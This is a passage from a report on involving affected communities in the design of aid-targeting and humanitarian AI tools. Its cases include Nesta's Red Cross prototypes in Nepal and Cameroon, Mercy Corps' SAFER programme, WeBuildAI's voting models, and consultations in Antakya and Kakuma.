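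People worried mostly about those close to them knowing their finances. Fourteen said it would be shameful if others learned about their money troubles, and nine feared jealousy if others learned that they were doing well. One woman had been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. Seven people said, unprompted, that they would worry less if someone far away, such as the government, had the same information.

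This does not mean that participants approved of the phone model. The interviews were about privacy in general and did not ask whether phone records were a fair way to choose recipients. Many participants assumed at first that the interviewers came from Novissi, which gave them a reason to speak well of the government. Two of the researchers had also helped develop the phone model.

The answers do suggest a weakness in community ranking. A ranking meeting asks neighbours to compare each other's poverty in public, and in Indonesia staff posted the lists of recipients at places such as food stalls and mosques. A family that hides its hunger may find this more intrusive than a computer reading its phone records, and its neighbours can't take into account hardship they don't know about.

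### A few visible criteria in Lebanon

Mercy Corps, an international charity, tried a third approach in SAFER, a cash programme for Lebanese families in the Bekaa Valley. It had previously used a formula to choose recipients. In autumn 2023, before the next phase, it held 16 focus groups with people from municipal lists of poor families. One man asked at the start whether the participants' opinion would matter or whether this was "just a typical questionnaire".

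*Will Our Opinion Matter?* (Genovese, 2023) reports that people found the formula behind the government's aid opaque and out of date. Many families had become poor in the economic collapse but still owned things from better years that few people would now buy. Participants wanted rules they could understand and reasons for rejections.

Mercy Corps replaced its formula with four categories: households headed by a woman, those headed by someone over 65, families with a child under five, and families with a disabled member. It then ruled out families with signs of wealth, such as a valuable car, a large property or a foreign domestic worker. Mercy Corps' *A Running Spring or a Dry River* (2025) explains that staff chose the categories using national data on food insecurity, and set the limits on age and family size so that the number of eligible families would fit the budget. Consulting the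 focus groups therefore changed the kind of rule Mercy Corps used, but its staff still chose the criteria.

SAFER received 6,576 requests to register for 2,300 places. Rejected families got a text message and could call a helpline to ask why. The recipients Mercy Corps interviewed knew why they had been chosen, how much they would get and when the payments would stop, which helped them plan.

All the evidence on SAFER comes from Mercy Corps. Programme staff interviewed four or five recipients from each of four types of family. People who depend on a monthly payment are unlikely to criticise it to the staff who run it. Mercy Corps acknowledges that the staff interviewed no rejected applicants, and it plans to study them separately. The interviews are good evidence that recipients understood simple criteria, but they can't show how many poor families the criteria missed.

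Mercy Corps certainly missed some families. Genovese had found that poverty in Lebanon cut across the usual humanitarian categories, yet Mercy Corps chose similar ones. An unemployed couple with healthy children aged seven and nine fits none of them, no matter how little the family eats. But the couple can see why they were turned down and argue that the rule is wrong, whereas a family rejected by the secret formula for refugees could not.

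### Who decides what need means

Suppose two households, each with two children, are being considered for the last payment. A widow's household spends $60 per person a month, most of it borrowed. A couple with steady jobs spends $55 per person. The neighbours choose the widow. Their choice is correct if need means being unable to earn a living, but if it means low spending, they have made two errors, because they left out the poorer household and paid the richer one.

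The Indonesian residents ranked widows as considerably poorer than other people with the same spending. They ranked large households as better off than small ones with the same spending per person, apparently because large households can share costs. They also ranked leaders' relatives as richer than their spending suggested, perhaps because these people can get help in a bad month. Residents' private rankings contained information about their neighbours' spending that the formula lacked, so ignorance does not explain these differences.

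Alatas and colleagues therefore compared each method's ranking with four measures of poverty. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure of poverty | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| How poor people considered themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

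The formula does better only on household spending, which its designers built it to predict. The second comparison similarly favours the community because it checks neighbours' rankings against other neighbours' judgements. People's ratings of their own position are the most informative measure, since neither method was designed to match them, and community ranking came closer. People can misjudge their own position, but anyone defending the formula has to explain why household spending is a better guide.

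The same problem affects the results from Togo. The rural survey did not measure spending, so Aiken and colleagues trained the phone model to predict the score from a proxy means test and counted its errors against that score. The 53% therefore measures how often the phone model disagreed with another formula, which explained only about half of the variation in household spending. SAFER shows the problem even more clearly. Judged by its own categories, it could have almost no errors, because officials can easily check whether a family has a child under five, but a low error rate would not show whether those families were the ones most in need.

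An experiment with Syrian refugees in Lebanon shows how much the definition can matter. In 2021 the UN agencies there tested four ways of dividing cash aid among 26 districts, based on low spending, how families coped with food shortages, what families ate, or several kinds of hardship combined. The agencies randomly assigned each household to one of the four and used the same formula to rank households within each district.

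Switching between the four definitions changed the amount of aid for about 35% of households. The district of Zahle had 15.6% of the refugees who were poor by the spending measure, but only 4.9% of those who were short of food by the coping measure, so its share of the aid budget fell by more than two-thirds when the agencies switched from the first to the second. Zahle is in a farming region, and many refugees there live in settlements where rent is low or free.

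Altındağ and colleagues hoped to learn which definition made the aid most effective. School enrolment rose by seven to nine percentage points under two of the four definitions, but otherwise the effects of the aid did not differ much. The agencies therefore could not use the results to choose a definition. That choice depends on which hardship people think aid should relieve first, and refugees in Zahle had as much reason as anyone to want a say in it.

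## How can affected people help to build a model?

Affected people can help define need, and they can also take part in the other choices that go into a model. In 2021 and 2022 Nesta, a British innovation charity, tried this with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon. The project ended with two prototype tools. Local people changed some details of both, but the partner organisations made the biggest choices. A few years earlier, researchers working with an American food charity had gone further in one respect by giving participants a vote on every allocation.

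### Six decisions people can influence

Nesta's 2021 briefing paper, *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, divides the making of an AI tool into stages and examines where people other than the developers could take part. The table lists six decisions, adapted slightly from those stages, for an invented model that predicts which households will need a boat when a town floods.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | What residents might change |
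|---|---|---|
| The problem | Whether a lack of boats is what traps people | They may say that families stay behind to guard their animals, so a safe pen would help more |
| The data | Whose past evacuations the model learns from | They can add families who waded out and appear in no rescue record |
| The inputs | Which facts about a household the model may use | They can object to a fact that someone could use against them, such as religion |
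| The objective | What the model predicts, and which mistakes are worse | They may prefer a wasted boat trip to a stranded family |
| The test | What counts as good enough, and who checks it | They can try the model on streets they know |
| The decision to use it | Whether to use the model, and when to stop | They may refuse it, or accept it only for planning |

Earlier decisions limit later ones. If people stay in a flood because of their animals, even a perfectly accurate model for sending boats won't get them off their roofs, and residents who join only when the model is tested can do little about it.

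The briefing paper also has its own four-level scale of participation, from giving views outside the development work to helping start and oversee the whole project. Unlike Arnstein's ladder, this scale mostly measures how often people take part and how closely they work with the engineers, rather than who can overrule whom. Nesta found almost no cases in which people directly affected by an AI system had co-created any stage of a model. The co-creators were usually the staff who would use the model.

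### Relief items in Nepal

After a disaster, the Nepal Red Cross gives families standard packages of household goods such as tarpaulins, blankets, saris, cooking utensils, buckets and rope. Families had complained to it for years that the packages did not meet their needs. Red Cross staff chose this complaint as the problem to work on, according to Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response*, the project's final report from 2022. The resulting tool, NFRI-Predict, estimates which of these "non-food relief items" different kinds of household would find essential after a flood. The Red Cross could use the estimates to stock the right goods in the right places before a flood.

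The project had no large dataset on what families wanted, so Red Cross volunteers surveyed households in Sindhupalchok, a hill district, and Mahottari, on the plains, both of which flood often. The project's code page, *cci nepal* (2022), reports 3,265 responses, half from men and half from women. Respondents described their household, imagined a new flood and said how important each of 22 items would be. They could then suggest others.

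The team used logistic regression, a simple kind of machine learning, because people can inspect how it reaches a result. The final models had seven inputs:

- the size of the household
- the percentage of members who are not male
- whether there is a child under five
- whether anyone has a health difficulty
- the share of members who earn an income
- the district
- what the house is made of

For each item, the model adds up weighted inputs, as a proxy means test does, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose, with invented weights, that a household's other inputs total 0.9 for blankets and that having a child under five adds 0.5. The total of 1.4 gives an 80% probability that the household considers blankets essential. Without the child, the probability would be 71%.

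The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of "essential" predictions that were correct with the share of essential items the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model for health and sanitary items scored 0.91, and the one for housing and clothing items scored 0.86.

These scores overstate how well the models work, because most respondents called most items essential. Nesta found that the models were poor at identifying the items a household could do without. If families called 85 out of every 100 items essential, a model that labelled every item essential would have an F1 score of about 0.92. Nesta argues that wrongly labelling an item essential does little harm, because the Red Cross already treats every item that way. But a model that made this mistake too often would recommend much the same package that families had complained about.

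The survey question probably contributed to the problem. A family may worry that if it tells a Red Cross volunteer it doesn't need a blanket, it won't get one. Asking each family to choose the five items it would want first would have given the model more to learn from. A trial with a few dozen residents might have shown this before volunteers visited more than 3,000 households.

### Why the model does not use ethnicity

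The project held workshops at the Red Cross headquarters in Kathmandu and in three districts, including Mustang in the mountains. Each district workshop brought together 17 to 33 Red Cross staff and volunteers, local officials and residents, some of whom had received relief items before. IFRC Solferino Academy's *Collective Crisis Intelligence* (2022), an account written with the two national Red Cross societies, says over 1,000 people took part in workshops in Nepal. Nesta's counts add up to fewer than 200, so the larger number may include people who only answered the survey.

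Participants helped to choose the inputs, and the team removed ethnicity because of what Nesta calls "local preferences". The models were as accurate without it. In *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI*, Peach and Berditchevskaia (2022), two members of the Nesta team, credit the change to community workshops. This is the project's clearest case of local people changing a model. An obvious argument for removing ethnicity is that a family that received fewer clothes because of it could reasonably call that discrimination.

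The removal may not have benefited everyone. When the team checked the models for bias, it found that they were worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups, who live mainly in Sindhupalchok. Differences between groups probably matter most for clothing, since the packages include saris and dhotis. A model can remain as accurate overall while getting worse for a small group. Among 1,000 families, for example, ten more mistakes about a group of 50 would not change the total if the model made ten fewer mistakes about everyone else.

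Nesta's published results do not show that removing ethnicity caused the weakness, which might have been there anyway. The team could have compared the error for each group with and without ethnicity as an input, then taken the results back to members of the two groups. The members might still have preferred to leave ethnicity out, but they would have known how that affected the error for each group.

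Removing ethnicity as an input also does not remove all information about it, because the model still uses district, which partly stands in for ethnicity where most members of a group live in the same district. The team could check for bias only because the survey had recorded ethnicity. Organizers of similar workshops should therefore ask participants separately whether the model may use a fact about them and whether anyone may record it to check the model's mistakes, since people could sensibly refuse the first and agree to the second.

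### What people in Nepal thought of the tool

Twenty-two staff members in Kathmandu, working in eight small groups, compared the tool with the existing procedure in imaginary emergencies. Six groups expected the tool to better match communities' needs and serve the most vulnerable, and five expected faster distribution. These opinions come from people who had never used the tool in a flood and whose own organisation had helped to run the project.

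Red Cross staff in Mustang also rated the model above the current procedure, but they would use it only if the team retrained it with data from their own district. They were right to ask for this, because the team had trained the model on data from the hills and the plains, and families living high in the mountains may need different things. The request came from the people who would have had to hand out the wrong goods, although an engineer might have made it too.

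One staff member in Mustang said that, because recipients and others had been involved, "it gives the true and correct information so we trust it". But involving people in the survey did not make the model good at finding unnecessary items, so a team should tell participants its error rates before asking whether they trust the result.

Local participants in both countries were willing to use the tools beyond their intended purpose if they were "good enough" or better than what they had, so they were not always more cautious than the engineers. Nesta presents this as practical realism, and it may well be, because a slow paper system also harms people. But most of the people rating the tools were aid workers, and a family that received the wrong package might set a higher standard.

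### Rumours in Cameroon

The tool built in Cameroon, Report and Respond, was for Red Cross volunteers who heard rumours about COVID-19 in the field. They had been writing them on photocopied forms, which other people later typed into a computer. The new tool was meant to work by text message, in French:

1. A volunteer hears a rumour and texts it to the service.
2. A machine-learning model matches it to one or more of eight categories, such as beliefs about masks or the belief that the epidemic is over.
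3. The volunteer receives an answer that Red Cross staff have prepared for that category.
4. A second algorithm groups new rumours by meaning, so that staff can spot a new one spreading and write an answer.

The team started with community feedback that the Red Cross had already collected and sorted. Staff in the capital, Yaoundé, checked 530 comments in three of the categories, and at least two people judged the existing label wrong for 130 of them, about a quarter. Training on those labels would have taught the model mistakes, so the team used only the other 400.

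The same work went badly with volunteers. After a short briefing, eleven of them checked labels for the remaining categories on their phones. Of the 50 results the team reviewed, 40 were wrong. Staff suggested that the task was monotonous or that technical problems had frustrated people, and Nesta adds that the volunteers may have misunderstood it. Adding more volunteers would not have helped, since several had made the same mistakes. Unlike the staff, the volunteers had no facilitator with them, so the results are no reason to think that volunteers can't do this work.

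On comments from Cameroon that were not in its training data, the model had an average F1 score of 0.86, but its score varied widely between beliefs. It scored about 92% for the belief that some people or institutions were making money from the disease but only 58% for the belief that the disease was real. In some categories, it was also worse at classifying comments from men. In a check of the second algorithm, 92% of the comments it had grouped together had a similar meaning.

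### How the blind spot came to light

Five members of the Cameroon Red Cross communications team then wrote new rumours to test the model, one to three for each category. The score fell to 0.75. Peach and Berditchevskaia credit Red Cross volunteers with finding the blind spot this revealed, but according to the project's final report, these five staff members found it.

Their rumours sounded more like real speech, and several belonged in more than one category. An invented example is "They only want us to wear masks so that they can sell them," which is about both masks and people making money from the disease. The team had designed the model to assign several labels, but it usually assigned only one because few of the comments it had learned from had more than one. A volunteer who texted this rumour might have received an answer about how masks work, when the person who had voiced it wanted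 to know who was profiting.

The team had also tested the model on comments from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where its score dropped to 0.74, which showed that it did worse on unfamiliar material. Through their rumours, the five staff members helped to identify one particular cause, which they said mattered for their work. The team did not fix the problem during the project, because retraining the model would have required new data with several labels per comment.

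Seventeen volunteers, in six groups, later compared the tool with their paper system. All six groups expected quicker answers with the tool, and five expected to meet people's needs better. Five groups trusted the tool at least as much as the paper system. In a questionnaire, all 24 volunteers at the workshops agreed that we should trust computers to help us understand community feedback, but some did not fully understand how the tool worked, so their agreement is weak evidence that it deserves their trust.

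### Who took part and what they could not change

Residents attended workshops in Nepal, while the participants in Cameroon were all Red Cross staff or volunteers. Volunteers often know the communities they work in well, but they also represent the Red Cross there. The people whose comments trained the model did not take part in the Cameroon workshops, and neither did those who would have received the answers, except for any who were also volunteers.

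| Decision | Nepal | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Red Cross staff chose it after complaints from communities | Red Cross staff and volunteers helped to define it |
| The data | Volunteers surveyed households | Staff corrected labels on existing feedback |
| The inputs | Workshop participants, including residents, influenced them | The model used the text of the rumour |
| The objective | Participants discussed criteria for judging the tool; the model predicted what families called essential | The Cameroon Red Cross chose the eight priority categories |
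| The test | Staff rated the tool; residents in Mustang discussed its effects | Staff wrote new rumours; volunteers rated the tool and checked groups of rumours |
| The decision to use it | Outside the project | Outside the project |

Residents in Nepal could suggest new relief items, and the team summarised the suggestions for the Red Cross. But the model could only recommend the 22 items already on the list, however many families asked for something else. Residents also had no chance to propose a different remedy, such as cash or a choice of goods at the point of distribution, either of which might have dealt with the original complaint without any prediction.

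In Cameroon, the category for comments about people making money from the disease raises a similar difficulty. Some people do profit from epidemics, occasionally by fraud. If a resident reported a real case of overcharging, someone would need to investigate it, and a prepared answer to a rumour would not help. The model could classify the comment by subject accurately without anyone checking whether it was true. Residents who had helped to design the tool might have asked for a way to submit such reports as complaints.

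*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, from the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, makes the general point that collecting data locally and holding workshops are not enough if decisions such as which model to use are still made elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of both tools, although removing ethnicity was more than a token change. Nesta itself places the participation at the third of its four levels, where people work with the technical team at several stages but do not help to oversee the project.

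### What became of the prototypes

Neither NFRI-Predict nor Report and Respond was ready for an emergency when the work ended in May 2022. For NFRI-Predict, Nesta recommended other modelling methods and new data from a mountain district. Report and Respond needed better categories and several labels per rumour. It also needed people to look after it, but the Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could develop AI models and no system for maintaining the data.

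IFRC Solferino Academy reported in June 2022 that the Nepal Red Cross would include the project's recommendations in its manual on relief items and was interested in predicting the need for blood donors. The Cameroon Red Cross was working to bring the method into other projects. Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders*, a page from the charity that hosts the project's funder, now lists the project as closed and the tools as prototypes. The code for both tools is public and is listed in *rcrc data science*, a catalogue of Red Cross data projects. The Nepalese survey responses are not public because they contain sensitive information. This protects the families, but it also means that an outside group could not retrain the model without the Red Cross.

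Such projects often stop before deployment. *Come to us first* (2024) studied 14 partnerships between community organisations and others on AI for social good, and only two of the projects were deployed. Many members of the organisations had expected a working tool, though they still saw value in the reduced goals. They asked to co-lead the projects from the early stages.

The technology in both prototypes is also old now. The project ended six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a current language model could probably sort rumours in French, including those that fit two categories, with far fewer labelled examples. That would have spared the volunteers tedious labelling, but people would still have had to decide which beliefs count as misinformation and who writes the answers.

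A more recent example of a co-built tool in use has to come from slightly outside emergency aid. *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) examines Commons Connect, which smallholding farmers in rural India use to support fairer planning. The tool is for long-term development, where people have more time to discuss a model than they do after a flood.

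### Giving every participant a vote

*WeBuildAI*, published by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in 2019, gave participants more direct power over a model's objective than either Red Cross project did. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation. A nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve a poorer area or have received nothing for weeks.

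Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations disagreed about how much factors such as travel time and the poverty of an area should matter in deciding who gets donated food. The researchers built a separate model of each person's preferences instead of asking everyone to agree on one rule. They showed the person two possible recipients that differed in these factors and asked which should get the food. After many choices, software could estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then pick whichever version represented them better.

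When a new donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. In this invented example, five models rank a shelter close to the donor, a food pantry in a poor area and a church hall.

| Whose model | First place (2 points) | Second place (1 point) | Last place (0 points) |
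|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Church hall |
| Another volunteer | Shelter | Pantry | Church hall |
| A donor | Shelter | Pantry | Church hall |
| A recipient organisation | Pantry | Church hall | Shelter |
| A staff member | Pantry | Church hall | Shelter |

The pantry gets 7 points, the shelter 6 and the church hall 2, so the food goes to the pantry. Three of the five models ranked the shelter first, but the other two ranked it last. All five ranked the pantry first or second. A Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over those that a bare majority loves and the rest dislike, which suits a charity that depends on the goodwill of several groups.

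Another reason for choosing the Borda count was that it tolerates the mistakes a model of someone's preferences will sometimes make. In a related paper from 2019, Anson Kahng and colleagues proved that, despite such mistakes, it is likely to give the same result as people's true preferences would. If a model wrongly swaps two neighbouring places in one ranking, the two candidates' totals change by only a point each.

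With this method, removing a losing candidate can change the winner, which is a weakness when allocating aid. Suppose someone removes the church hall from the list because it has no refrigerator. Each model now ranks two candidates, and the shelter beats the pantry by three points to two. The church hall had no chance of winning, and nobody changed their mind about the other two, but the food now goes to the shelter instead of the pantry. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible can therefore change the result without changing any votes.

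Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the most weight to the charity's own staff, who they apparently thought understood the whole operation best. The people who ate the food were not a separate group, so their interests counted only as far as others took them into account.

### Results and objections

The gains described above, in participants' trust and in the priority given to poor areas, are good results for a first attempt. Participants also felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the work exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from voting. Staff under pressure may have called organisations they knew would answer, and a simple rule written by one careful manager might have corrected that too.

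Later critics mostly objected to how little a person can express by choosing between options. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi discuss systems that assign pupils to schools. They argue that satisfying individual preferences when resources are scarce can hold back progress towards justice. A family can rank schools, but that does nothing to improve a bad one. In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, a critical survey from 2023, Michael Feffer and colleagues object that researchers often reduce participation to collecting preferences in a form that a computer can easily use.

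This criticism applies strongly to aid. A displaced mother could tell the software whether a family with a disabled child or one with no income should get the last payment. She could not use it to say that the agency should find money for both, or to ask why the agency keeps a quarter of the budget for another programme. Even if her answers were sincere, the agency could use them to present a shortage as the community's own choice.

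Voting models can still be useful despite these criticisms. Someone has to choose a recipient before the food spoils, and a method that uses many people's views is better than one that uses only the engineer's. Besides voting, participants need meetings where they can question the list of options, the budget and whether to use a model at all.

Even an accurate model of a prejudiced person's preferences will be prejudiced. In the imaginary village with 80 settled households and 20 newcomers, accurate models of the settled households would outvote those of the newcomers, just as the households themselves would. Gandu and Gautam (2025) encountered a real conflict of this kind during two years of work with a non-profit in southern India that supports women facing domestic abuse or mental health crises. While designing a system to manage the organisation's knowledge, they found that some practices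 among key members of the community upheld caste hierarchies. They had promised to follow the community's values, and now had to ask whose values those were.

Leaving caste out of the inputs would not be enough, because other facts, such as the street a family lives on, can reveal it. Mushkani and colleagues propose broad common standards for local bodies, and such standards could guarantee every group a share of the aid in proportion to its need. A team could also compare the results for each group after the vote, as the Nepal team did to check for bias. The team should tell participants about any such limits at the start.

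### Running a co-design project

Nesta suggests five questions to answer before starting: who defines the process and what success looks like, who needs to take part, what their participation is for, how the team will reward them and how the project will close. Experience in Nepal and Cameroon makes some of the answers more concrete.

The team should first meet with residents before anyone has promised a model. Residents can describe the problem they want solved, and the team can compare a model with something simpler. For stocking relief goods, the simpler option might be a table of what families in each district asked for. If the table works nearly as well as the model, it is the better choice because any warehouse manager can read and correct it.

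Preparation took much longer than the partners expected. Negotiating access to existing data took many months, and long contract talks delayed everyone. Local Red Cross teams were used to carrying out projects that others had designed, and moving to shared decisions took time. A funder who wants co-design should therefore pay for a preparatory period and let the partners change the plan afterwards. Nesta also wants funders to require evidence of how affected people took part.

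People also need something to react to. In both countries, demonstrations and visualisations made AI easier to understand, though technical faults in the prototypes sometimes frustrated people enough to cancel the benefit. Nesta later used short demonstrations in workshops with earthquake survivors in Türkiye. A paper mock-up with five imaginary households needs no electricity and lets residents point out results they think are wrong.

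Facilitators matter as much as the materials. The Cameroon Red Cross trained its own staff first and had them train the volunteers. It reports that this gave the volunteers more ownership and prepared staff to supervise them. Any task that people will do alone on a phone is worth trying with three or four of them first. In the labelling exercise, checking each person's first ten answers would probably have revealed the confusion before all eleven volunteers had finished.

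During the project, the team should keep a list of what participants asked for, what the team changed or refused in response, and why, and should read it back to them. Useful entries would include "We removed ethnicity, and this is what happened to the accuracy for each group" and "You asked for other relief items, but the model cannot include them yet". This takes little work and lets participants see whether they had any influence while there is still time to object.

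The partners should agree on how the project will close before they write any code. Once it closes, someone has to own the data, pay for the server, retrain the model when conditions change and respond when it goes wrong. If no local organisation can take that on, residents deserve to know before they give up their time that they are helping with an experiment and may never get a working tool.

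## What happened when earthquake survivors and refugees were consulted?

Few agencies will spend a year building a model with residents, but asking people for their views is quicker and cheaper. In November 2024, Nesta held workshops with earthquake survivors in Antakya, in southern Türkiye, about a damage assessment model. In December, CDAC Network and the media charity FilmAid Kenya asked refugees in Kakuma about AI more generally. The British government supported both exercises, and CDAC Network was also one of Nesta's partners. People in both places discussed AI readily and sensibly, but neither exercise obliged an aid agency to act on what they said.

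### The damage assessment model in Antakya

Earthquakes struck Antakya in early 2023, and more than 80% of its buildings reportedly collapsed. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes workshops the charity held there to test part of an "AI Safety Label". The label is meant to help aid agencies without technical experts decide whether to use a tool in a particular place. It would combine a technical review of the tool, a check on whether the agency can use it properly, and the views of the people it would affect. The workshops tested the last of these.

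The tool was Automated Damage Assessment, a Red Cross model that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. Nesta does not say which Red Cross society built it. It was probably the Netherlands Red Cross, which publishes such a system as open-source software and used automated assessment in Antakya in 2023. In that system, one model outlines the buildings and another estimates the damage by comparing each building before and after the disaster. Margutti (2021) presented an early version, calling the models "good enough for first estimates" and saying there was more work to do.

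*Complementarity of Field and Remote Sensing Based Damage Assessments* (Buznego Puerto, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the Netherlands Red Cross's first, automated estimate of damage in Antakya with inspections by a Turkish ministry. The software, using images from February, identified only 59% of the damage that the ministry found on site. People who examined images from April by eye found 24% more damage than the software. At those rates, if inspectors had recorded 1,000 damaged buildings, the software would have found about 590 and the people about 730.

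Satellite images are taken from directly above, so they can miss a building whose roof is intact but whose lower floors have failed. Some of the gap may also come from later aftershocks, whose damage could appear in the April images and the inspections. Either way, an agency that relied on the February estimate would have planned for far too few homeless families.

### What 24 residents saw and said

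Nesta's Esther Moss and a local trainer, Zeynep Sanduvaç, ran two workshops in Turkish with 24 residents. The workshops drew on deliberative polling, in which people learn about a question and discuss it before they vote. Short animations explained how people currently assess damage, what AI is, how the tool works, where it fails and which safety measures might help. Between the animations, participants talked in groups, asked experts questions and voted in polls. They weighed faster and safer assessments against the risk that the tool would underestimate damage and lead to an unfair division of aid.

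| What participants thought | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive about using the tool in future responses in their area | 92% |
| Important that agencies involve people like them in decisions about AI | 92% |
| Enjoyed taking part | 96% |
| Safety measures that agencies should put first | Staff training and monitoring of the tool's impact, followed by checking its results |

In a group of 24, 92% is 22 people and 96% is 23.

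Participants compared the tool with what they had seen after the earthquake, when many of the people assessing damage were survivors themselves. Hale reports in *How can humanitarian organisations use AI safely?* that one participant said AI could judge buildings "without being influenced by emotions". Hale works for Sphere, a humanitarian standards organisation that was a partner in the project. He concludes that people may welcome AI where human decisions have disappointed them, but adds that it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a machine's mistake.

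The participant had a point, since a grieving inspector might grade one house too harshly and the next too leniently. But a tool without emotions can still make errors that all lean the same way. A model that relies on satellite images, which don't show the lower floors, will keep underestimating the damage. The animations covered the tool's limitations, but Nesta's account does not mention the 59% figure, so it is unclear whether participants heard it. People might vote differently if told that the tool found 59% of the damage in their own city, rather than that it "can underestimate damage".

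The poll also doesn't show what participants thought they were approving. Someone could reasonably welcome the tool for deciding how many tents to send to Antakya but reject it for deciding whose home qualifies for a repair grant. An error in the number of tents is spread across a whole district and later counts can correct it, while an error about a grant falls on one family.

### How much the poll can show

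Nesta calls the 24 residents a diverse group but does not explain how it chose them. Workshops in Antakya would have missed most survivors who moved away after losing their homes. Even if the residents had been a random sample, 22 positive answers out of 24 would be compatible with support anywhere from about 74% to 98% in the wider population.

The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. Nesta designed the label, made the animations, helped run the discussions and reported the results, and it wants to develop the label further. This does not make the results wrong, but people who have enjoyed a workshop may be reluctant to disappoint their hosts. Nesta does not report how participants felt about the tool before they saw the animations, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

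The workshops are better evidence that such a conversation is possible. One successful attempt is enough to show that communities can sometimes be involved in decisions about technology, though Nesta had often heard that these are too complex. One participant with only a primary school education said they now understood AI and could explain it to others. But Nesta goes too far in suggesting that such exercises can open up a mandate to experiment with AI, because twenty-four people can't give permission on behalf of a city, particularly if nobody there chose them to.

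### A safety label that bound nobody

Nesta used the results to write a prototype label for the tool in southern Türkiye. The label records which risks participants found acceptable, which safety measures they wanted and whether an agency should use the tool. Nesta describes the label as a form of independent assurance, but the prototype's technical evaluation was not yet independent, because the Red Cross evaluated its own tool.

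Participants had good reason to prefer staff training. In a survey of humanitarian organisations that Hale reports, only 6% of respondents said they were highly familiar with the risks of AI, and 57% had received no training or guidance or knew of no policy on it. However, agency staff would carry out all three of the top measures. Families also need a way to require an inspection when their ruined flat looks sound from above.

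The label, which the charity Elrha describes as "conceptual", did not commit the Red Cross or anyone else to those measures. The humanitarians Nesta spoke to agreed that the sector badly needed practical guidance and that accountability to communities mattered. But they couldn't see their own organisations signing up to such a label unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies piloted it first.

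### The focus groups in Kakuma

In March 2024, CDAC Network showed an audience in London a short film, made with FilmAid Kenya, in which people in Kakuma described what they would like AI to do for them. CDAC Network's *Why we urgently need a humanitarian manifesto for AI* calls this a first attempt to explore how to consult refugees about AI.

The larger exercise began that December. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that 193 people in Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement took part in structured focus groups, which FilmAid Kenya and trained local facilitators helped run. *SAFE AI* describes the exercise as a pilot and stresses that it depended on trust FilmAid Kenya had built in the camp over years. An organisation that arrived with a new tool and three months of funding could not easily repeat it.

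CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* (2025) presents the pilot as a response to the absence of efforts to involve crisis-affected people in AI. The network's page for the brief calls the pilot the first documented effort to engage refugee communities in AI design and governance. That may be true of refugees, but Nesta's project in Nepal had already involved people from flood-prone communities in building a model.

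Participants wanted a say in decisions. One told the facilitators that "we refugees are the ones affected". The research also found that organisations that had consulted people there before had sometimes ignored what they said. According to McElhinney, refugees also talked about trust, accountability and who bears the consequences when a system fails, and their comments challenged assumptions about neutrality and shared risk. If an agency's tool makes a mistake, for example, the agency may have to rewrite a report, while a refugee may go without a meal. These findings are themes and quotations, so they do not show how many of the 193 people agreed.

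Their distrust of consultation had a basis in earlier experience. *To be a refugee, it's like to be without your arms, legs* (Duale, 2020) found that refugee leaders in Kenya helped carry out programmes but had no part in planning them. According to *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (Yahya, 2025), the four food-aid categories followed much the same pattern less than a year after the focus groups.

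The two consultations also differed in scope. Nesta asked about a single tool because it believes people can discuss a specific use more easily than an abstract idea. The focus groups in Kakuma could raise wider concerns, such as who bears the consequences of an agency's mistakes, but unlike Nesta's participants, they had no particular system to accept or reject.

### Is the main obstacle power or knowledge?

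*From experimentation to engagement* (Suge and colleagues, 2026), the academic paper on the Kakuma fieldwork, puts much more weight on power than on refugees' lack of AI knowledge. As McElhinney and colleagues summarise its argument, the barriers to participation are the ones that have long undermined the aid sector's promises to affected people. Agencies treat participation as a token gesture, face no consequences for breaking their commitments, and consult people without giving them influence, none of which would change if refugees were taught about machine learning.

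Organisations that refugees cannot vote out or stop paying hold most of the power. Donors decide what to fund and on what conditions. Agencies choose the tool and sign the contract, and companies decide how the underlying model works. Refugees mainly supply the data, often with little choice. Foni Joyce Vuni, a refugee and researcher who spoke at the London event, said that she would not get services unless she gave her data, yet nobody was accountable to her for how it was used.

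The criticism of workshops in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, by Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham (2026), applies here too. They do not want to leave outsiders to decide matters such as which model to use, how much risk to accept and who answers for mistakes. In their view, genuine consultation lets people disagree with an institution's assumptions and challenge its categories. What happened to the Antakya label fits this view, because the residents' advice could count only if donors or large agencies decided it should.

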